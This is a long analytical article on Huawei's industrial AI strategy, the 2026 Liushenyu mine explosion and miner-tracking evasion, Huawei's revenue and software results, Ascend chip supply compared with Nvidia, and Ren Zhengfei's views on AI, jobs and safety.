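On the evening of 22 May 2026, a gas explosion in the Liushenyu coal mine, also in Changzhi, killed 82 people, injured 128 and left two missing, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). It was China's deadliest mine accident in more than a decade, and its death toll equalled a seventh of all mine accident deaths in 2020.

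Wang's (2026) video reconstruction for the Beijing News, *82人遇难2人失联*, reports that the mine had twice the posted number of workers underground and was producing coal while still being rebuilt. At least one underground sensor was working, because it triggered a carbon monoxide alarm that night. Carbon monoxide comes from burning, so the explosion may have already happened when the alarm went off. None of the news reports names a supplier of the mine's monitoring systems or mentions Huawei.

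The State Council, China's cabinet, set up an investigation team led by the emergency management ministry. The team first met on 27 May, according to The Beijing News' *国务院成立山西留神峪煤矿“5·22”特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故调查组* (2026). The team does not appear to have published a final report by early December, so there is still no official account of why the gas built up or what ignited it.

Inspectors had chances to act before the explosion at Liushenyu. The national mine safety agency had listed it as a mine with severe hazards in 2024. The county's party chief visited the mine a few months before the explosion and later came under investigation, as Phoebe Zhang (2026) reports in *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account*. By July the authorities were also investigating six people from the agency's Shanxi bureau, according to Wu (2026), in *国家矿山安全监察局山西局已有6人被查，此前山西特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故致82人死亡*.

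### Miners who disappear from the system

The month before the explosion, the agency had announced that every coal mine in normal production or construction was sending safety data to its national network, which could track more than 940,000 underground workers. Du's investigation for China Youth Daily, *务必确定他在哪* (2026), explains how the tracking works and how mines get around it.

Each miner is supposed to carry a card that sends out a radio signal. The system locates the card by measuring how long the signal takes to reach several base stations. One newer version has a theoretical accuracy of 0.3 metres, but the system can't locate a miner who has left the card elsewhere or never had one. A Henan miner told Du that his foreman sometimes sent part of the crew down with old lamps that had no card inside. He thought this was because the official limit on workers per shift was too low to get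 the job done. In Hebei, inspectors noticed a card that had not moved for four hours and discovered that eight workers had left their cards outside the working area to avoid an overcrowding alarm.

This also weakens the evidence on staffing. If a mine reports fewer people underground after installing a new system, it may have automated some jobs or stopped counting some workers. Huawei's customers may not be undercounting, but a count from the mine's own location system can't rule it out.

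Basic equipment can also be missing or faulty. In June 2026 inspectors in Shanxi found problems at two mines that a better AI model would not have done much to fix. According to China.com's *山西两煤矿存重大隐患拟被罚860万 重大事故隐患曝光* (2026), one mine's card readers kept failing for long periods, and the other lacked required methane sensors and was hiding working areas from the authorities.

The government still wants more AI in coal mines. A plan for 2026 to 2030, announced in August, calls for pilot mines, robots in dangerous jobs and AI models designed for coal. It targets disaster-prone mines and those that have had major accidents for upgrades (Zhang Weilan, 2026, *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines*). This should enlarge the market for Huawei, but also for the robot makers the article describes.

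The mine safety agency has since ordered a more direct use of AI. Jiang (2026), in *推进矿山安全治理模式向事前预防转型*, reports for Legal Daily that underground coal mines have until the end of June 2027 to install cameras that count everyone going in and out. Software will compare this count with the location system's and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than ten people. Mines must also monitor their coal output and electricity use, which can reveal work in areas they have not declared.

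The required accuracy of 95% is a little loose for that threshold. With 247 people underground, as at Liushenyu, a camera system could miscount by 12 and still meet the standard. But it should easily detect a mine where half the workers have no card. The agency's existing software has produced more than 20,000 leads this year, of which inspectors have confirmed over 1,300, or roughly one in 15. To make the new data harder to falsify, the order forbids suppliers from giving mines any password that would let them change it.

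## Huawei's accounts, the return of chips, and Ren's later view of AI

Ren forecast that new business would make up for lost phone revenue in 2021, but Huawei's total revenue fell by 28.6% that year, according to its annual report. The drop was 254.6 billion yuan, or about $40 billion. Even by Ren's own estimate of what the world's coal mines could generate, Huawei would have needed a large part of that market immediately to make up the difference.

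The figures from 2022 onwards come from Huawei's 2025 annual report, in billions of yuan:

| Year | Revenue | Operating profit | Net profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 72.5 | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 121.4 | 113.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 42.2 | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 104.4 | 87.0 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 79.4 | 62.6 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 96.9 | 68.0 |

Part of the fall in revenue came from the sale of Honor. Huawei described its sales to phone networks as stable in 2021 and its sales to businesses as growing steadily, so nearly all of the fall must have been in consumer products. Sales to industrial customers came nowhere near replacing the lost revenue. By the end of 2021, Huawei and its telecoms partners had signed more than 3,000 contracts for industrial 5G. Even if 3,000 contracts had all dated from that year and Huawei had kept all the money, each would have needed to bring in 85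 million yuan to make up the loss.

Net profit nevertheless rose by 76%. At its 2020 margin, Huawei would have made an operating profit of about 52 billion yuan in 2021, roughly 70 billion less than it reported. Lower selling and administrative costs account for 9.3 billion of the difference. The sale of Honor probably accounts for much of the rest, though the headline figures don't show that gain separately. Profit fell sharply in 2022 on almost the same revenue, which also suggests that much of the 2021 profit came from one-off income.

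### What brought the revenue back

By 2025 revenue was only 1.2% below its 2020 peak. Two-thirds of the recovery since 2022 came in a single year, 2024. Huawei has changed its business lines since 2020, when it divided its customers mainly into phone networks, businesses and consumers, so a full comparison by line isn't possible. The 2025 report gives these figures, again in billions of yuan:

| Business line | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
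| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networks and computing ("ICT infrastructure") | 365.4 | 375.0 | +2.6% |
| Consumer products | 339.0 | 344.5 | +1.6% |
| Digital power | 68.6 | 77.3 | +12.7% |
| Car technology | 26.2 | 45.0 | +72.1% |
| Cloud | 33.3 | 32.2 | −3.5% |
| Other | 29.6 | 7.0 | −76.4% |

Cars, power and cloud can't account for the whole recovery. Together they brought in 154.5 billion yuan in 2025, while total revenue was 244.1 billion higher than in 2021. Even if all three had earned nothing in 2021, more than a third of the increase would have come from elsewhere, mostly phones, networks and computing. The timing suggests that phones were important, since Huawei returned to high-end 5G phones in August 2023 with a processor made in China, and 2024 was its first full year of selling them.

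In 2025, by contrast, car technology added 18.9 billion yuan in revenue, as much as the whole company's net growth, because a slump in "other" revenue cancelled out the gains elsewhere. The car business had lost money for years, according to Zhang's *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain 'Steady'* (2026). Huawei says AI helped its computing business while a weak investment cycle hurt networks, but it reports their revenue together, so we can't tell how much AI chips brought in.

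Huawei doesn't report the legions' revenue separately, so outsiders can't tell whether the coal legion earns 1 billion yuan a year or 10 billion. Judging by what the legions sell, most of the work for mines, roads and ports belongs under networks and computing, and some of the AI services under cloud. The solar and data centre energy legions belong under digital power, which makes that line the best available indicator of how the legions are doing. It is growing well, but Huawei had a solar business before it had a solar legion, and digital power also includes other products.

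### The software turn, five years on

Huawei met the first target of its software push, 200 million HarmonyOS devices by the end of 2021, and reported more than 220 million in its annual report for that year. Many of these were existing phones that received an update, and they could still run Android apps.

HarmonyOS 5, which dropped built-in support for Android apps, was a harder test because developers had to make new versions of their apps. By the end of 2025, more than 36 million devices ran HarmonyOS 5 or 6, and Huawei's store had over 350,000 apps and services. Huawei also reports more than 10 million registered HarmonyOS developers, or about one for every four devices. Registering must therefore take little commitment, and the number of apps is a better measure of developer support. Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's rotating chairwoman and Ren's daughter, wrote in her letter for the 2025 annual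 report that HarmonyOS had crossed the "line between life and death".

On open source, Huawei also did what Ren had asked for in his memo. It donated openEuler, its operating system for servers, to a Chinese foundation in 2021, and reports more than 16 million installations. MindSpore, its AI software, is open source too. But Huawei has also joined the foundation behind PyTorch, a rival developed in the US that most AI researchers use, presumably because it saw that customers would rather keep the tools they knew. Several Huawei developers won PyTorch awards in 2025.

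Cloud is the only software-heavy business that Huawei reports separately in its accounts, and it is small. Outside customers paid 32.2 billion yuan in 2025, less than 4% of Huawei's revenue. Sales to other parts of Huawei brought the total to 72.1 billion, so more than half of the cloud business's revenue came from within the company. Outside revenue fell, which is a poor result during an AI boom, although Huawei says it was concentrating on core services.

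In the memo, Ren also imagined Huawei dominating Europe, the Asia Pacific and Africa. In 2025, 70% of Huawei's revenue came from China and 24% came from those three regions and the Middle East combined.

### "Hardware as the main way to make a profit"

In her letter, published at the end of March 2026, Meng wrote that Huawei should keep making its profit mainly from hardware and restrain its expansion. She said the company should be willing to give things up now to allow greater growth later.

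This reversal is smaller than it first appears. Ren never told staff in 2021 that software should earn most of the money, and a company that gives code away has to make money from something else. Free software can help to sell phones and servers, and Meng still wanted to spend more on tools for developers. The view of hardware did change. Ren had turned to software partly because advanced hardware was so hard to make, but five years later Meng was relying on hardware for profit. Ren had once compared Huawei's platform to fertile soil, and Meng also wanted a "silicon-based" version of that soil.

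Her letter allows for the legions, since it says technical and industry experts will go into customers' businesses together and combine Huawei's many products to solve their problems. But she calls internet companies the main investors in computing infrastructure and the source of the most advanced demand. She says Huawei will adjust its products and organisation to suit them, whereas in 2021 it rearranged its staff to serve coal mines.

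### Why AI needs the chips that Huawei lost

Large AI models need far better chips than a gas detector does. Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of numbers after each batch. The leading models need tens of thousands of AI chips for this, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. When the model is in use, the chips have to read its numbers from memory again for each new piece of text, so slow memory holds up even a fast processor.

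US controls restrict China's supply of both the processors and the memory used for AI. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC, the manufacturer Huawei relies on, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Fast AI chips also use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and China has only begun to make it in quantity.

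Huawei has responded by moving closer to chipmaking, which Ren had ruled out as an investment in 2021. In his November 2025 talk to the contest winners, he said Huawei had recruited more than 3,000 graduates from remote regions three years earlier and trained them for chipmaking and precision manufacturing.

In September 2026 Guo Ping, chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that Huawei wanted to become the Nvidia of communications and computing. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) translates the talk. Guo said that Huawei's main advantage was helping customers build good models and running any model efficiently on its hardware. Having its own models mattered less, he said, which leaves a modest role for Pangu. Like Meng, he ruled out expansion, and he named connectivity and computing as the two fields to concentrate on.

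### Less than 4% of Nvidia's output

Guo admitted that China was behind in computing power, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says*. Epoch AI has estimated how far behind Huawei is. It first worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source, and so how many chips it could finish in 2026:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units |
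| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, ordinary memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign memory | 80,000 |

That makes 1.5 million chips, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI converted both totals into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which gives Huawei 3.8% of Nvidia's computing power. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, the figure could stay at around 1% until 2028.

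The unit numbers are uncertain because nobody publishes figures for smuggled memory, but no plausible correction would close a gap this wide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, compares individual chips and also projects that the gap will grow, from about five times to seventeen by 2027. Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 is 17.5 times. Both estimates draw on the two companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

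Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's worldwide output is also a poor guide to Huawei's sales prospects. Chinese customers can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so many of them must choose between an Ascend and something worse. Huawei could sell every chip it makes and China could still be short of computing power.

### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei's reply is to join many chips into one machine, which it calls a SuperPoD. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, acknowledged that the company still trailed Nvidia in single chips and in the software and developers around them. He also promised a new Ascend chip every year, each with double the computing power of the last.

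Huawei has already installed systems of 384 chips for internet companies, banks, telecoms firms and power companies. The next version, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950 chip at 2 petaflops (2 million billion calculations a second) at low precision, and Nvidia's B300 at 13.5. On paper, the full 8,192-chip SuperPoD would reach about 16,400 petaflops, matching about 1,214 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks of 72 chips each.

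One advantage for Huawei in this comparison is that its fast network extends much further than Nvidia's. Data moves between Nvidia's racks at about a ninth of the speed it moves within them. Huawei's wider network suits models made up of many "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text, because engineers can spread the experts over many chips and the messages between them are small.

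But Huawei's network also slows down with distance. The machine has eight pods, each with 16 racks of 64 chips, and data crossing between pods shares connections that can become congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic local, but Huawei's is still immature. Epoch AI writes that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia.

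Linking chips can get more useful work out of the ones Huawei has, and that may be enough for a single customer. But it doesn't add to the supply, and China as a whole remains short of chips. A SuperPoD needs almost seven Ascends to match the rated performance of one Nvidia B300, and Huawei makes only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia.

### Ren expects a surplus

In November 2025, a doctoral student asked Ren how Huawei would cope with limited resources, and he answered that there would be too much computing power. In the English minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus*, he expects this "in the near future", while in the Chinese minutes he says only that it will happen later.

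Ren argued that engineers can predict how chips will improve, but nobody can predict demand, which might not grow in a straight line. This doesn't show that there will be a surplus. Unpredictable demand could just as easily exceed supply, and in 2026 Huawei was putting slower memory in half its chips because it couldn't get enough of the fast kind. The argument works better as a warning against building too much, and Meng's letter uses the same contrast between technology and demand to support her call for restraint.

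Ren was franker about chips later in the talk. The Chinese minutes record him saying that Huawei was in many respects at least a generation behind other Chinese companies in the chips it used, because they could still buy American technology. He said Huawei had been forced into self-reliance, and that a company doing everything itself could not compete with globalisation. He also ranked AI below communications networks among Huawei's current priorities, since computing power without a network was an "island".

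### What Ren thinks AI is for

A coach at the same meeting asked when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would arrive. Ren gave no date. He said the United States was pursuing general intelligence and superintelligence, along with questions about what humans are and where society is going. He said China was studying how to use AI to create value and solve development problems, for example to make cities safer, improve schools and run mines without miners.

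This contrast oversimplifies the two countries, since China's DeepSeek builds general models and American companies sell AI to factories and hospitals. It describes Huawei's interests better, because a company that can't match Nvidia's chips has good reason to want applications to decide the contest. Ren gave visitors from Indonesia and Belarus similar advice, telling them to lead in using AI and leave the race for the biggest models to others.

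Ren told the Belarusian professor that IT companies would contribute 2% of the value AI creates and the industries using it would contribute 98%. He gave no study or calculation to support the split, so it is best read as emphasis. If he is even roughly right, though, industrial AI could help steelmakers and mines a lot while adding little to Huawei's revenue, because Huawei is one of the companies sharing the 2%.

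### Jobs

In 2021 Ren presented unmanned mines mainly as a way to keep people out of danger. By 2025 he was also talking about the workers who would lose their jobs to automation. If a factory makes 100 units with workers and 120 without them, he said, the country is richer and can afford to retrain those who lost their jobs. He suggested offering vouchers to pay for courses and turning empty schools and factories into training centres.

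The example leaves out who owns the 120 units. If the factory owns them all, the country's wealth has grown but the workers have lost their wages. The vouchers would then depend on a tax or other transfer, which Ren didn't describe. He did ask how the wealth should be shared, and called it a new problem to solve. Retraining may also be slow. Huawei took three years to turn young graduates into manufacturing workers, and a 50-year-old miner would probably find the change harder.

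Ren saw the problem in software engineering as well as manual work. He said that AI had already taken over about 30% of software engineers' workload and that the share might reach 60% or 70%. He also said that unmanned operations weren't advancing faster because a slower pace was needed to keep society stable. That is an unusual argument from a seller of automation, but he didn't specify a maximum pace or say that Huawei would turn down a customer who wanted to go faster.

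### Thanks to Trump, and little on AI safety

Ren sounded much more confident about chips when he spoke to The New York Times in October 2026. *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that he predicted China would eventually overtake the United States in chips, and asked the reporters to thank Donald Trump, whose sanctions had pushed Huawei into self-reliance. Eleven months earlier, he had said self-reliance was forced on the company. The two statements are compatible, but thanking Trump makes more sense now that Huawei's revenue has recovered. His prediction about chips cannot be tested yet because "eventually" sets no date. The newspaper published the interview on 26 November, two days after a New York jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud linked to Iran. Huawei said the verdicts had no merit.

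Ren has said very little about the safety of AI. In the 2025 talk he described AI that protects people, by predicting gas explosions or checking trains, and he discussed unemployment. He did not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI, how criminals or armies might misuse it, or how developers should test a model before releasing it. He called himself an amateur on AI and said Huawei would look three to five years ahead, leading scientists ten to twenty, and sociologists and anthropologists beyond that. For the last group he recommended the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus*, and said the young people in the room might find out in 20 years whether Harari was right. The 2026 remarks that Stan reports are about sanctions and chips.

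Ren's view on this can't be inferred from company policy or from what others at Huawei have said. The company has had six principles for governing AI since at least 2021, and a task force to apply them. Xu made the bluntest statement on the subject in September 2026, when he said that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks American ones were reporting and should build faster, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*. Ren's call for slower automation doesn't contradict this, since he was talking about how quickly factories and mines replace workers, and Xu about how quickly laboratories improve their models, but it is not known whether Ren agrees with Xu.
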